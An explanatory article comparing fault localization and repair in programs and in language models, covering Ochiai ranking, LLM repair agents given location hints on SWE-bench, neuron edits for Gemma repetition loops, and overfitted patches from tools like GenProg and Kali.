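# Why finding where a model goes wrong rarely tells you how to repair it

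## Locating and repairing faults in programs and in language models

Debugging a computer program combines localization, which means identifying the part responsible for a behaviour, with repair, a change meant to replace the faulty behaviour with the intended one and leave everything else as it was. Software engineers have partly automated both, and researchers now attempt both on large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of the work often remains after the fault is found, as a program of a few lines can show.

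```
1  def mean(values):
2      total = 0
3      for i in range(1, len(values)):
4          total = total + values[i]
5      return total / len(values)
6
7  print(mean([12, 9, 15]))
```

The function `mean` should return the average of a list of numbers. For 12, 9 and 15 it should return 12, but line 7 prints 8. The loop on line 3 starts from 1, but Python counts list items from zero, so the loop skips the first item and the sum is 24 instead of 36. In the terms of *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2003), line 3 is the defect, the wrong sum is an infection of the program's state, and the printed 8 is the failure. A defect doesn't always cause a failure. For the list 0, 9, 15, the function returns the correct average, 8, because the skipped 0 adds nothing to the sum.

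There are at least four ways to make line 7 print 12. A hurried programmer could change any 8 to 12 just before printing, where the failure appears. Zeller mocks this habit in *Fixing the Defect*, a set of teaching slides, with a patch that sets `x` to 25.15 whenever `y` is 17 because the function that computes `x` had gone wrong for that one value. A less obvious mistake is to change line 5 to divide by one less than the length of the list. That gives 24 / 2 = 12, but only because the first item happens to equal the average; for 3, 9, 15 it also gives 12, but the average is 9. Most programmers would start the loop on line 3 from 0. But setting `total` to `values[0]` on line 2 also works for every non-empty list, and it leaves the "defective" line 3 unchanged.

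### Finding the place, choosing the change, checking the result

To repair a fault, someone has to find its location, choose a change, and check the result. Automatic repair tools divide the work in the same way. *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one phase that returns suspicious code, another that generates candidate patches, and a third that runs tests to filter them. Researchers often score only the first task. *From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews twelve recent localization methods built on language models. Six of the papers presenting these methods report no repair experiment, and only two test the locations with an agent that searches and edits the code on its own.

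The tasks do overlap. Zeller points out that to show something caused a failure, you have to alter it and see the failure go away. But the change that proves a cause may be a poor repair, and a cause need not be an error at all. Replacing the 12 at the start of the list with 0 makes the output right, so the 12 is a cause of the wrong output, even though there is nothing wrong with it.

Checking a patch requires a standard, which can be a test suite or a specification. A test suite lists inputs with the results they should produce. A specification states what the program should do in general, such as "return the average of any non-empty list". Repair tools seldom have a specification and rely on tests instead, which is why *Ranking Plausible Patches by Historic Feature Frequencies* (2024) treats the suite as a partial specification. A patch is plausible if it passes every test used to accept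 it. It is correct if it gives the intended behaviour on all inputs, including those no test covers, or, as *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) puts it, if it "fixes and only fixes the bug". With line 7 as the only test, all four patches above are plausible and two are correct. The other two are cases of test overfitting, which means they pass the tests that guided the repair but fail on other inputs. The one that turns 8 into 12 also gives the wrong result for the list 0, 9, 15, which the program handled correctly before the patch.

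Researchers define "correct" differently. Zhang and colleagues require a correct patch to be equivalent in meaning to the developer's. This definition is convenient but stricter than it looks. Given an empty list, the line 3 patch fails with a division by zero and the line 2 patch fails with an index error, so they are not strictly equivalent. Only the specification could determine whether the difference matters. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, of which 45 differed in their text from the developer's, and some of those changed a different part of the code.

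An experiment with human programmers shows how much locating, explaining and repairing a fault can differ. In *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017) paid twelve people, eleven of them professional software engineers, to debug 27 real errors in `find` and `grep`, two widely used C programs. For each error, the participants received a bug report and a failing test. They had to identify the faulty statements, explain how the error came about, and write a patch. They largely agreed on the location and the explanation. For most errors, more than three quarters of them named the same top location, and on average about ten of the twelve gave essentially the same diagnosis.

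Although the participants agreed on where the faults were, many of their patches were wrong. Of the 290 patches, 282 passed the test that had been failing, but only 182 (63%) passed the researchers' code review. Sixty of the rejected patches broke something that had worked before, and 22 fixed the error only in part. The 63% should not be taken as a general rate for professional work, because the only hard requirement on participants was to pass the one test.

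One of the errors shows the gap between locating a fault and repairing it. The command `find -mtime -2` should list files younger than two days, but it listed files exactly two days old instead. The function that read the minus sign also moved a pointer past it, so the sign was gone on a second call. Participants' correct repairs included passing the function a copy of the pointer and moving the pointer back after the first call. One incorrect patch moved it back only when the sign was a minus, which left `-mtime +2` broken. For 18 of the 27 errors, at least one correct fix differed in concept from the original developer's.

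### The parts of a transformer

The corresponding work on language models is called language model repair. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) defines it as a targeted modification of a trained model that corrects a specified failure while preserving unrelated behaviour. Describing where such a modification is made requires a rough outline of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

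A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module and an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"), and each of these adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer ℓ as

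$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where h is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for each possible next token.

The attention module consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head calculates how relevant the other positions in the text are to the current one and brings in information from them. The MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. Each number between the two multiplications is a neuron. Training sets the weights, which are the entries of all these matrices. The activations are the numbers the model computes for a particular input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that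 researchers still use for experiments, has 124 million weights and 12 layers of 12 heads each. A site is the place where someone makes a change. It can be a layer, a head, a set of weights, or a direction in activation space, meaning a particular pattern across many activations.

A common way to look for the part of a model responsible for a behaviour is ablation, which means setting the output of a head or a layer to zero and measuring how much the behaviour changes. The heads of a layer mix their outputs through a shared matrix before they reach the residual stream, so it is easy to write code that removes a slice of the mixture instead of one head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and compared the faulty method with the correct one on GPT-2 small. The two methods gave lists of the five most important heads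 that had no head in common.

### Three kinds of model repair

One fault can introduce all three kinds. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 4, a family of openly available Google models that tend to get stuck when they write long factual lists. In one run, the smallest model, E2B, was asked to name the 88 constellations. It got most of the first 47 entries right, then wrote "Volans" 41 times.

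Weight editing changes chosen weights without any training. Lazaridis and colleagues reversed the sign of one neuron's outgoing weights in layer 10 of E2B, and the loops disappeared on the prompts they had used to choose the edit. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the wanted behaviour, and the training procedure determines how the weights change. Liquid AI's Antidoom method does this for loops by finding the points where they begin and training the model to prefer a different continuation there. Steering changes activations while the model runs but leaves the weights unchanged, so switching it off restores the original model. Hiraoka and Inui, whose experiment Lazaridis and colleagues discuss, changed the activations of a set of "repetition neurons" and so controlled how probable a repeated token was.

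A repetition penalty works on the output, much like changing the 8 to a 12 before printing. It makes every token less probable once it has appeared. In E4B, the next model up, a strong penalty turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus", and in 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task the code deteriorated until it hit the length limit. Making the repair inside the model avoids this, but the best place to make it is not necessarily where the signal is strongest. In E2B, ablation pointed to layers 13 to 15, while the edit that worked best changed layers 10 and 12.

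### The size-matched random control

If an edit at a located site cures the loops, the location may have been right, or any change of that size might have stopped them. A size-matched random control tests this by applying the same repair at randomly chosen sites of equal size. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) made this comparison for truthfulness. It optimized a steering intervention on 16 attention heads that earlier analysis had linked to truthful answers, and the result came close to the best possible. The same procedure on 16 random heads often came close too, so the success of the steering was not evidence that the chosen heads were the right location.

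"Equal size" can mean several things, and a weak match doesn't rule out other explanations. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of steering in a model that handles images and text, describes random sets with the same number of neurons, random sets that also match the number in each layer, and random sets that match how active the neurons are. When the site is a direction, the control is a random direction of the same length.

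The number of random draws matters too. Huang compared the five top heads for a word-copying task with 1,000 random sets of five. Ablating the chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on fresh examples, against an average of 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. No random set did as much damage as the chosen one. This is strong evidence that the chosen heads matter more than others, but weaker evidence that they are specific to copying. In Huang's larger rerun, their extra effect on copying, compared with an unrelated arithmetic task, was indistinguishable from that of random heads. The experiment also measured damage, whereas a control for a repair has to apply the repair itself at random sites. Lazaridis and colleagues did that for Gemma 4, but with only five random edits per model. With so few, an edit at a chosen site that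 was no better than a random one would still beat all five one time in six. The chosen sites outperformed the random ones most clearly in E4B and were indistinguishable from them in the 26B model.

### Where the comparison with software is weak

A programmer can see that line 3 is wrong because somebody wrote it for a purpose. Engineers chose Gemma 4's architecture and training procedure, but nobody wrote its weights, which came from training. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Experiments can establish causes in a model much as in a program, since one can change an activation, run the model again and compare. Zeller's method for finding a defect, however, is to follow the program's states until a sound one turns into an infected one, which requires being able to tell the two apart. Anyone can work out that `total` should be 36, but nobody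 knows what value neuron 3,513 in layer 10 of E2B should have at the forty-eighth constellation.

The parts of a model also serve many behaviours. Programs share parts too, but a programmer can search for every place that calls a function before changing it. No comparable list exists of the behaviours that depend on a neuron, and individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated. This overlap is well documented, and it is enough to make the side effects of changing a neuron hard to predict from its location alone. Barez and colleagues discuss a possible reason for it, superposition, the hypothesis that models represent many more features than they have dimensions and so have to overlap them. Superposition remains unconfirmed in large models.

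People also seldom write down a model's intended behaviour. This differs from software only in degree, since most programs lack a full specification too, and Zeller remarks that without a formal one "there are no errors, only surprises". But `find` at least has a manual, and a test of it has a definite answer. To count loops, Lazaridis and colleagues had to define a loop, as either a short sequence of tokens repeated at the end of the output or four consecutive list entries with the same content. Against human judgment on 81 outputs, 88% of the loops their detector flagged were real, and it caught 82% of the real ones. A model that replaced the 41 entries reading "Volans" with 41 different invented constellations would still pass the loop detector. They also counted distinct entries and checked one list, of the US states, against the right answers.

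## What fault localization adds to software repair

Spectrum-based fault localization ranks the lines of a program by how suspicious they look in its tests. A faulty line should run often in tests that fail and seldom in tests that pass. A tool therefore runs every test, records which lines each one executed, and notes whether it passed. For each line it counts the failing tests that ran the line, n_f, and the passing tests that ran it, n_p. The usual way to turn these counts into a score is the Ochiai formula, which Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, writes in the form

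$$s = \frac{n_f}{\sqrt{N_f\,(n_f + n_p)}}$$

where N_f is the number of failing tests in the whole suite. The score is the geometric mean of two proportions: the share of failing tests that run the line, and the share of the tests running the line that fail. It is 1 for a line that every failing test and no passing test runs, and 0 for a line that no failing test runs.

Suppose two tests fail. If both of them and one passing test run a line, that line scores 2/√(2 × 3) = 0.82. If both of them and six passing tests run a line, it scores only 2/√(2 × 8) = 0.50, because more passing tests run it. The tool sorts the lines by score, and a repair program then tries to patch them, starting with the highest.

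Suppose three tests call the `mean` function on the lists [12, 9, 15], [7] and [0, 9, 15]. The first two fail (for [7], the loop never runs and the function returns 0), and the third passes. Lines 2, 3 and 5 run in all three tests and score 0.82. Line 4 runs in one failing and one passing test and scores 0.50, so it ranks below the other three, which are tied. The correct patches changed lines 2 and 3, while the careless patch divided by the wrong number on line 5. More tests wouldn't break the tie, since every call of the function runs all three lines. The score also can't show what a line should be, because it depends only on which tests run the line.

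### Assumed locations and the ranking of repair tools

*You Cannot Fix What You Cannot Find!* (Liu, Koyuncu and colleagues, 2018) examined 14 repair tools for Java, at least 11 of which ranked code with the Ochiai formula. Researchers had been comparing such tools by counting how many bugs each fixed in Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs with tests and the developers' own fixes. But the tools didn't start from the same information. HDRepair took the faulty method as known and only had to rank the lines inside it. SimFix used a newer version of the coverage software than the others. With the version most of the tools used, the faulty code appeared somewhere in the ranked list for only 263 of the 395 bugs, and at the top for 45. The newer version raised the 263 to 321, which gave SimFix a chance at 58 more bugs. Six other formulas did about as well as Ochiai.

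To measure how much knowing a bug's location helps repair, Liu and colleagues built a simple tool called kPAR, which applies six common repair patterns to each suspicious line. With an ordinary Ochiai ranking, it fixed 18 bugs correctly. When the researchers gave it the faulty file it fixed 22, with the faulty method 23, and with the exact lines 36, more than the 34 reported for SimFix, the best of the published tools. A basic tool given the right lines can fix more bugs than a sophisticated one that has to find those lines, so the number of bugs fixed is weak evidence of which tool writes better patches.

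The number of bugs for which kPAR found a plausible patch rose much less, from 49 with the ordinary ranking to 55 with the exact lines. Better locations mostly turned wrong patches into right ones. kPAR stops at the first patch that passes the tests, so if irrelevant lines rank high, it may accept a wrong patch there and never reach the fault. In other cases it ran out of time, or the faulty line wasn't on the list. Localization matters a great deal for a tool that tries patterns line by line, but even with the exact lines, kPAR left 359 of the 395 bugs without a correct fix.

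### Agents that search for themselves

A language model agent decides where to edit by reading the bug report, searching the code and running commands, rather than by working down a list of suspicious places. In *SHERLOC*, Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) measured five models in two agent frameworks and found that they spent 48% of their turns locating the fault before they wrote a first patch. One might expect a good list to save much of that work and prevent edits in the wrong place.

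Shi and colleagues tested this expectation with six localization methods, all of which use language models. LocAgent, CoSIL and OrcaLoca start from a written bug report, so the researchers ran them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from Python projects. This benchmark is an imperfect test, partly because models may have seen its bugs in training. AutoFL, SoapFL and FlexFL start from a failing test, so they ran on 854 bugs from a later version of Defects4J. GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did the repairs, each controlling a deliberately plain agent whose only tool was the command line. Each model tried every bug four times, once without a hint and once with each of the three relevant localizers' lists added to its instructions. This made 24 settings, 18 of them with hints, and 16,248 repair runs.

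The hints did not raise the success rate. It fell in 17 of the 18 settings, and the changes ranged from −4.45 to +0.40 percentage points. No single change was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The 17 falls are weaker evidence of harm than 17 independent results would be, because three localizers share each no-hint baseline, and a baseline that scored high by chance would make all three look worse. The experiment is still good evidence against a large general benefit.

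Many individual results changed, even though the totals changed little. With LocAgent's hints, Gemini fixed 41 bugs that it had failed to fix without them, and failed on 44 that it had fixed without them. Some of this is probably chance, since each model tried each bug only once per setting, and an agent can get different results on the same task.

Even when the first place on the list was right, success changed by only −2.56 to +1.71 points, depending on the setting. A poor list could lower success by more than a good list raised it. OrcaLoca missed the right place entirely for 106 of the bugs it passed to GPT-5.6 Luna, and on those bugs the model's success fell from 60.4% to 48.1%. Comparing well-localized bugs directly with badly localized ones does not isolate the effect of the hints, because bugs that are easy to find tend to be easy to fix. Without seeing AutoFL's output, GPT-5.6 Luna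 fixed 79.2% of the Defects4J bugs that AutoFL located correctly and 63.0% of those AutoFL missed.

The agents' own searches explain much of the result. Without hints, they opened a file that the developers' patch had changed in 88.6% to 99.4% of runs, depending on the setting. Hints barely changed those figures, but they helped agents reach such a file up to about two steps sooner. Agents usually began with the suggested files even when every suggestion was wrong. In 13 of the 18 settings, more than half of the runs that began with wrong files later reached a correct one, although Gemini did so less than half the time on Defects4J.

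Reaching the faulty code sooner reduced the repair agents' token use in 16 of the 18 settings, by up to 31.3%. But when Shi and colleagues included the tokens used by the localizers, the total was higher than without a localizer in 13 settings, and more than twice as high for GPT-5.6 Luna with OrcaLoca.

### The place and the cause

Real localizers make mistakes, so Shi and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Luna locations taken from the developers' patches. These hints named either the files the patch changed or the functions and other named units inside them. In other runs, they gave the model a description of the bug's cause, alone or with the correct functions. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed.

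| Hint | SWE-bench Verified | Verified, location clues removed | SWE-bench Multimodal | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4 | 68.4 | 33.3 | 50.2 |
| True files | 74.2 | 72.4 | 34.6 | 52.0 |
| True functions | 76.2 | 73.0 | 35.2 | 53.8 |
| Cause | 77.8 | 75.4 | 40.0 | 52.9 |
| True functions and cause | 80.0 | 81.4 | 42.1 | 52.9 |

For the second column, a model rewrote the bug reports to leave out clues to the bug's location. The Multimodal tasks come with images, and the 221 Pro tasks need larger repairs, which change nearly four files on average.

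Giving the true locations alone added between 0.8 and 4.6 points, and helped most when the bug report gave few clues. It also cut the tokens spent on repair by between 11.3% and 39.2%, though no tokens were spent on finding the locations. Giving the cause of the bug along with the true functions added a further 3.8, 8.4 and 6.9 points on the first three sets of tasks, but nothing on Pro.

Knowing the cause of a bug might help where knowing its location does not. Someone who knows only that line 3 of `mean` is faulty still has to work out what is wrong with it, while someone who knows that the sum leaves out the first item can already rule out dividing by a smaller number. However, the model that wrote the experiment's descriptions of causes had access to the developers' patch. It was instructed to leave out locations and fixes, but an accurate description of a cause often reveals most of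 the fix. The gains in the table are therefore probably larger than those from a diagnosis made without the patch.

Tamoyan and colleagues' system, SHERLOC, has to make its diagnosis without the patch. For each suspicious place it produces a short report on why the place is relevant, what the root cause seems to be, how one might fix it, what other code depends on it, and which tests the change affects. The researchers passed the reports to repair agents in ten combinations of model and framework on SWE-bench Verified. The success rate rose by 4.39 points on average. (They also give a figure of 5.95, but this takes the better of two versions of the reports in each combination, which nobody could do before seeing the results.)

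The quality of the report seemed to matter a good deal. In one combination, the agent fixed 75.9% of the bugs whose reports another model had graded very good, against 61.6% of all bugs without reports. It did worse than that baseline on bugs whose reports got low grades. These figures cover different sets of bugs, so part of the gap may again arise because easy bugs tend to get good reports. Each report also suggests a solution as well as a cause, so we can't attribute the average gain to either one.

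### Repairs outside the reference patch

In all these experiments, the "true" location is where a developer happened to change the code. If the developer of `mean` had repaired line 3, a benchmark would count line 2 as wrong, even though a correct repair can go there.

Shi and colleagues found that a model's successful patches for the same bug often change different lines. They examined every case in which the same model had produced at least two successful patches for a bug in different settings. The patches changed different lines in 39.3% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and 44.7% on Defects4J, and different files in 11.6% and 9.9%. When two patches change different lines, at least one of them must also differ from the developers' reference patch in the lines it changes. The successful patches are only known to be plausible, so the proportions could be different among correct ones.

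Many faults consist of missing code, so there is no faulty line to find. In SWE-bench Verified, 20.0% of the reference patches only insert new code, as do 28.8% in Defects4J. For these bugs, a method that ranks existing lines can at best identify a line near where the new code belongs.

Shi and colleagues also read 40 runs in which every suggested location was wrong by the benchmark's standard. In 23 of them, the agent still made its main edit at one of those locations, and nine of those patches passed the tests. Each of the nine was either a valid repair in a different place from the developers' or a bad patch that the tests didn't catch.

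### A fresh attempt as the control

When a model's short program fails its tests, an alternative to repairing it is to have the model write it again. Jha compared the two approaches. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-26B wrote solutions to Python problems from three benchmarks, and 488 of the programs failed the full set of tests.

Ochiai could localize only 44 of the 488 failing programs (9.0%) from the public tests, which are the tests a user would have. It needs at least one failing test, and 212 of the programs passed every public test and failed only hidden ones. When Jha let the localizer use a much stronger suite that included hidden tests, the number rose to 177. For most of the others, the lines tied for the top score covered more than 60% of the program, which is the same problem as with `mean`, on a larger scale.

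The main comparison tested three methods on the 177 programs. For a localized edit, Jha removed the most suspicious lines (usually a single line) and had the model fill the gap using the code before and after it. For a random edit, the model filled a gap of the same length elsewhere in the program. For a fresh attempt, the model received only the original problem, without the failed solution. Each method had 16 attempts per program and counted as solving it if any attempt passed all the tests.

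Fresh attempts solved 40 programs that localized edits did not, while localized edits solved only three that fresh attempts did not. Of the fresh attempts, 10.1% succeeded, compared with 4.4% of localized edits. The difference was statistically significant for each of the two Qwen models. There was no clear difference for Gemma, but it contributed only 34 programs. Jha then added a fourth model, Mistral-Small-24B, with 62 failed programs of its own. Fresh attempts solved 25 of these that localized edits did not, and localized edits solved none that fresh attempts did not.

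The main weakness of the localized edits was repetition. In 48.9% of attempts, the model wrote back exactly the code that Jha had removed. The same model had written the rest of the program, which still implied the faulty line. Sixteen fresh attempts produced about 13 different programs on average, while 16 localized edits produced fewer than four. Even among attempts that changed the program, 8.5% of localized edits succeeded, compared with 11.3% of fresh attempts, so repetition doesn't explain the whole difference. Removing five lines instead of one almost eliminated the copying, but localized edits still succeeded less often than fresh attempts.

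A localized edit takes about 22 generated tokens and a fresh attempt takes about 371, so comparing them by number of attempts is a little unfair to the edits. But 16 localized edits together solved only 6.8% of the programs, while the first fresh attempt alone solved 10.1% and 16 fresh attempts solved 27.8%. Localized edits do better only when the token budget is too small for even one fresh attempt.

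The random edits are a control, matched in size to the localized edits. Localized edits solved 11 programs that random edits did not, and the reverse was true of one program. Localized edits succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, compared with 1.1% for random edits.

Jha nonetheless calls this result only suggestive, with good reason. It is significant only when the three models' results are pooled (p = 0.019 after correction), which treats the models as interchangeable. The analysis plan had made the tests within each model primary, and none was significant; the lowest corrected p-value was 0.087. Jha had also decided in advance that localized edits would have to lead by at least five points, but they led by 3.2 (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 6.2). The comparison also relies on hidden tests to find the suspicious lines. On the 44 programs that the public tests could localize, localized edits led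 seven to one, which is not significant after correction. So the location probably does matter here, but a dozen programs are too few to establish it.

### Where file-level hints did help

Al Awad and Ivanov (2026), in *Loc2Repair*, got a more encouraging result on the same 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using an agent based on the same simple framework that Shi and colleagues used. Two small models predicted which files needed changing, and the researchers added these predictions to the repair agent's instructions as starting points. Across three repair models, the success rate rose from 44.7% without hints to 48.9% with one predictor and 49.1% with the other. It reached 52.4% when the hints were the files that the developers had actually changed. Hints improved the success rate in all nine comparisons with the same repair model without hints.

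The statistical evidence is weaker for the predicted files than for the true ones. Each model ran once per condition, and Al Awad and Ivanov did not correct for multiple comparisons. Applying Holm's method, the correction Shi and colleagues used, to the nine published p-values leaves all three results for true files significant but only one of the six for predicted files. The pooled results are stronger, although they count the same 500 bugs three times. A modest real benefit still seems the most plausible interpretation.

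Part of the disagreement with Shi and colleagues probably comes from differences between the repair models. The models in Loc2Repair fixed between 37.4% and 53.4% of the bugs without hints, and giving them the true files added 6.6 to 9.2 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Luna fixed 73.4% without hints, and the true files added 0.8 points. The accuracy of the hints can't explain that difference, because both sets of files came from the developers' patches. A model that already finds the right file nearly every time gains little from being told which file it is. Tamoyan and colleagues also found that weaker agents gained more from SHERLOC's reports.

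Time limits may also have played a part. Al Awad and Ivanov counted a run as a failure if it hadn't produced a valid patch within 30 minutes, and hints shortened runs by an average of 52 to 154 seconds, depending on the source of the hints. Some bugs may have been counted as fixed only because the hints helped the agent finish in time. Shi and colleagues set generous limits on cost and steps to keep early stops from affecting their results.

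The hints also differed in detail. Loc2Repair named files and left the agent to choose within them, whereas the localizers in Shi and colleagues' experiment suggested particular functions or lines. How much each level of detail helps depends heavily on whether the model can explore the code itself. In *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026) gave GPT-5-mini a single prompt, with no tools and no second try. With only the bug report, it fixed 3.6% of the SWE-bench Verified bugs. When the prompt also contained the true files, it fixed 56.2%. Marking the exact lines to change as well brought this to 56.4%, one more bug out of 500. The files made such a large difference because without them the model had no code to read. An agent can open the files itself, so the same information raises its fix rate by only a few points. The best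 of the 61 combinations the researchers tried reached 63.4%, and it included extra files that the developers had not changed.

Fixed pipelines fall in between, since the stage that writes the patch can rarely return to the search. In *RGFL*, Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026) improved the localization stages of one such pipeline, Agentless, and left its patch-writing stage unchanged. Success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 51.6% to 58.2%. For the 209 bugs still unsolved, they then replaced wrong locations with true ones, level by level. Supplying the true files fixed 14 of the 28 cases in which the pipeline had picked wrong files. Supplying the true functions fixed 29 of 111, and the true lines 33 of 175. In another 21 cases, the pipeline had found the right file, function and lines on its own but still produced a failing patch.

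A precise location can even hinder the repair. One bug in Django, a Python web framework, required adding a new method to a file. When the model received just the true file, it followed the pattern of similar methods nearby and wrote the new one correctly, with an optional argument called `alias`. When the prompt singled out the true functions, the model omitted the argument and the patch failed. Sepidband and colleagues found nine bugs that the pipeline failed to fix with the true functions but fixed with the true file alone.

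Jha points out that neither Loc2Repair nor SHERLOC has a control for retrying or for random locations. The compute used to run a predictor might have covered part of another unaided attempt. Without a test using randomly chosen files, it also isn't certain how much of the gain depended on the files being right, although the larger gain from true files suggests that a good part of it did. Jha's own result doesn't settle what a retry control would show. A model can discard a ten-line function and write another, but it can't rewrite Django, so retrying on a large project means sending the agent back to the same faulty code. Retrying also helps only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded, and Jha's experiment used the full test suite, including hidden tests, to choose.

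## Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Most repair tools that rely on tests use a procedure called generate-and-validate. They produce many candidate patches, run the tests on each, and accept one that passes. GenProg, a much-studied tool for C programs, takes a faulty program and a set of tests. At least one test must fail, to show the fault, and the passing tests represent behaviour the patch should preserve. In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs, at about $8 each.

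In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues describe how GenProg generates patches. It first uses the tests to find suspicious statements, much as Ochiai-based tools do. It then creates random patches that delete some of these statements or insert copies of statements from elsewhere in the same program, since a programmer who got something wrong in one place may have got it right in another. GenProg runs the tests on each patched program and scores the patch by a weighted count of the tests it passes. Patches with higher scores are more likely to survive into the next round, where GenProg combines and alters them. It stops when a patch passes every test or time runs out.

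A Python version of GenProg could not repair `mean`. No statement in `mean` reads the first item of the list, so deleting and copying statements cannot add that item to the sum.

### The patches that GenProg accepted

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the published patches of GenProg, RSRepair and AE. RSRepair makes changes similar to GenProg's but searches at random, while AE searches without randomness. Random search may do almost as well as GenProg's guided search, because most of the bugs had only one failing test and the score doesn't measure progress until a patch passes it. The researchers reran the original tests, checked the outputs, and compared the remaining patches with the developers' repairs.

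| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | – | – | 27 | 3 |

RSRepair's developers had tried only 24 of the 105 bugs, so its counts of bugs are not comparable with the others.

Over two thirds of the patches from the first three tools failed the tests that were supposed to have validated them. They had been accepted because the scripts that ran the tests were faulty. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of 78 scripts checked only that the program exited without signalling an error, and did not check the image. The test script for the PHP language was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch that made PHP crash could count as a success.

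Of the 181 patches that passed, 163 amounted to a single deletion of functionality. Often the failing test was the only one that used some feature, and removing the feature made the test pass. One libtiff bug was a badly written check for integer overflow. The patches removed the check, which reopened an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

This led Qi and colleagues to build Kali, a tool that can only remove things. It deletes a statement, forces an `if` to go one way, or makes a function return early, and it accepts a patch that passes all the tests. As the table shows, it did at least as well as the other three. It had at most 1,700 candidate patches per bug, compared with tens of thousands for the older tools, and unlike GenProg, it didn't need a developer to tell it which file to change. So neither genetic search nor copying code had added anything measurable on these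 bugs.

Kali also shows that a patch can change the right line without fixing the bug. For 24 bugs, it found a plausible patch but no correct one. In 13 of these cases, the wrong patch changed the same line as the developer's patch, and in five more it changed the same function. In the web server lighttpd, Kali deleted code that the developer had kept but put inside an `if`. Qi and colleagues suggest giving such patches to programmers as clues to where the fault is, which seems about right.

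Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. The researchers corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again on the bugs it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all wrong. After they added a test against each of these, it produced no patches. A stronger test suite can only filter the candidates, and GenProg probably had very few correct ones. SPR, a later tool, could generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have generated only three of those patches.

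### Tests kept back from the tool

Qi and colleagues judged patches by reading them, while Smith and colleagues measured the same problem with a second test suite that they withheld from the tools. Smith's team used 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that students had submitted in an introductory course. The instructor had written one suite from the assignment's requirements. The researchers generated the other by running KLEE, which looks for inputs that exercise every branch of the code, on the instructor's solution.

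Guided by the instructor's tests, GenProg found a patch for 60% of the faulty programs it tried and RSRepair found one for 57%. Every patch passed all the tests the tool had used, but the median patch from either tool passed only 75% of the held-out suite. When a program already passed most of its tests, RSRepair often made it worse, because there was more working behavior to break. Patches were better when the tool had more of the instructor's tests.

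One student's program for finding the median of three numbers worked except when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second, in which case it returned nothing. The researchers used the generated suite to guide GenProg in repairing it. One of the resulting patches returned the third number in almost every case where the second was smaller than the first. For 6, 2, 8, the patched program returns 8, although the student's original correctly returned 6. The patch still passed the generated tests because only one of the six (2, 0, 1) had a second number smaller than the first, and its median is the third number.

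With a different random seed, GenProg found another patch, which returned the third number only after the program had ruled out the other two. This patch is correct for every input. Smith and colleagues call it reasonable apart from some faulty equality checks left over from the student's code, but those checks are harmless, because if two of the three numbers are equal, that value is the median. The correct patch and the wrong one passed the same tests, and which one GenProg found depended on the random seed.

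The students overfitted too, and their final programs often failed held-out tests. Each time they submitted a program, they learned how many of the instructor's tests it passed but not what the tests were. The median student did slightly better than the tools, but the difference was not statistically significant. These students were beginners, so the comparison is weak evidence about professionals, although the professionals in Böhme's experiment also wrote many wrong patches that passed the one required test.

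### Counting the candidates

Some made-up numbers show why this happens. Suppose a tool can generate 1,000 candidates for a bug, of which 2 are correct, and each wrong one has a 2% chance of passing the tests. About 20 wrong patches will pass, along with the 2 correct ones. A tool that accepts one of the 22 at random will be right about 9% of the time, even though the tests rejected 98% of the wrong candidates. With c correct candidates, w wrong ones, and a chance p that a wrong one passes, the proportion of passing patches that are correct is roughly

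$$\frac{c}{c + wp}$$

If the tests pass 1% of wrong patches instead of 2%, the share of passing patches that are correct rises to 17%. Letting the tool make more kinds of change can lower that share. If it then has 5,000 candidate patches and 3 are correct, about 100 wrong ones pass at the 2% rate, and the share drops to 3%.

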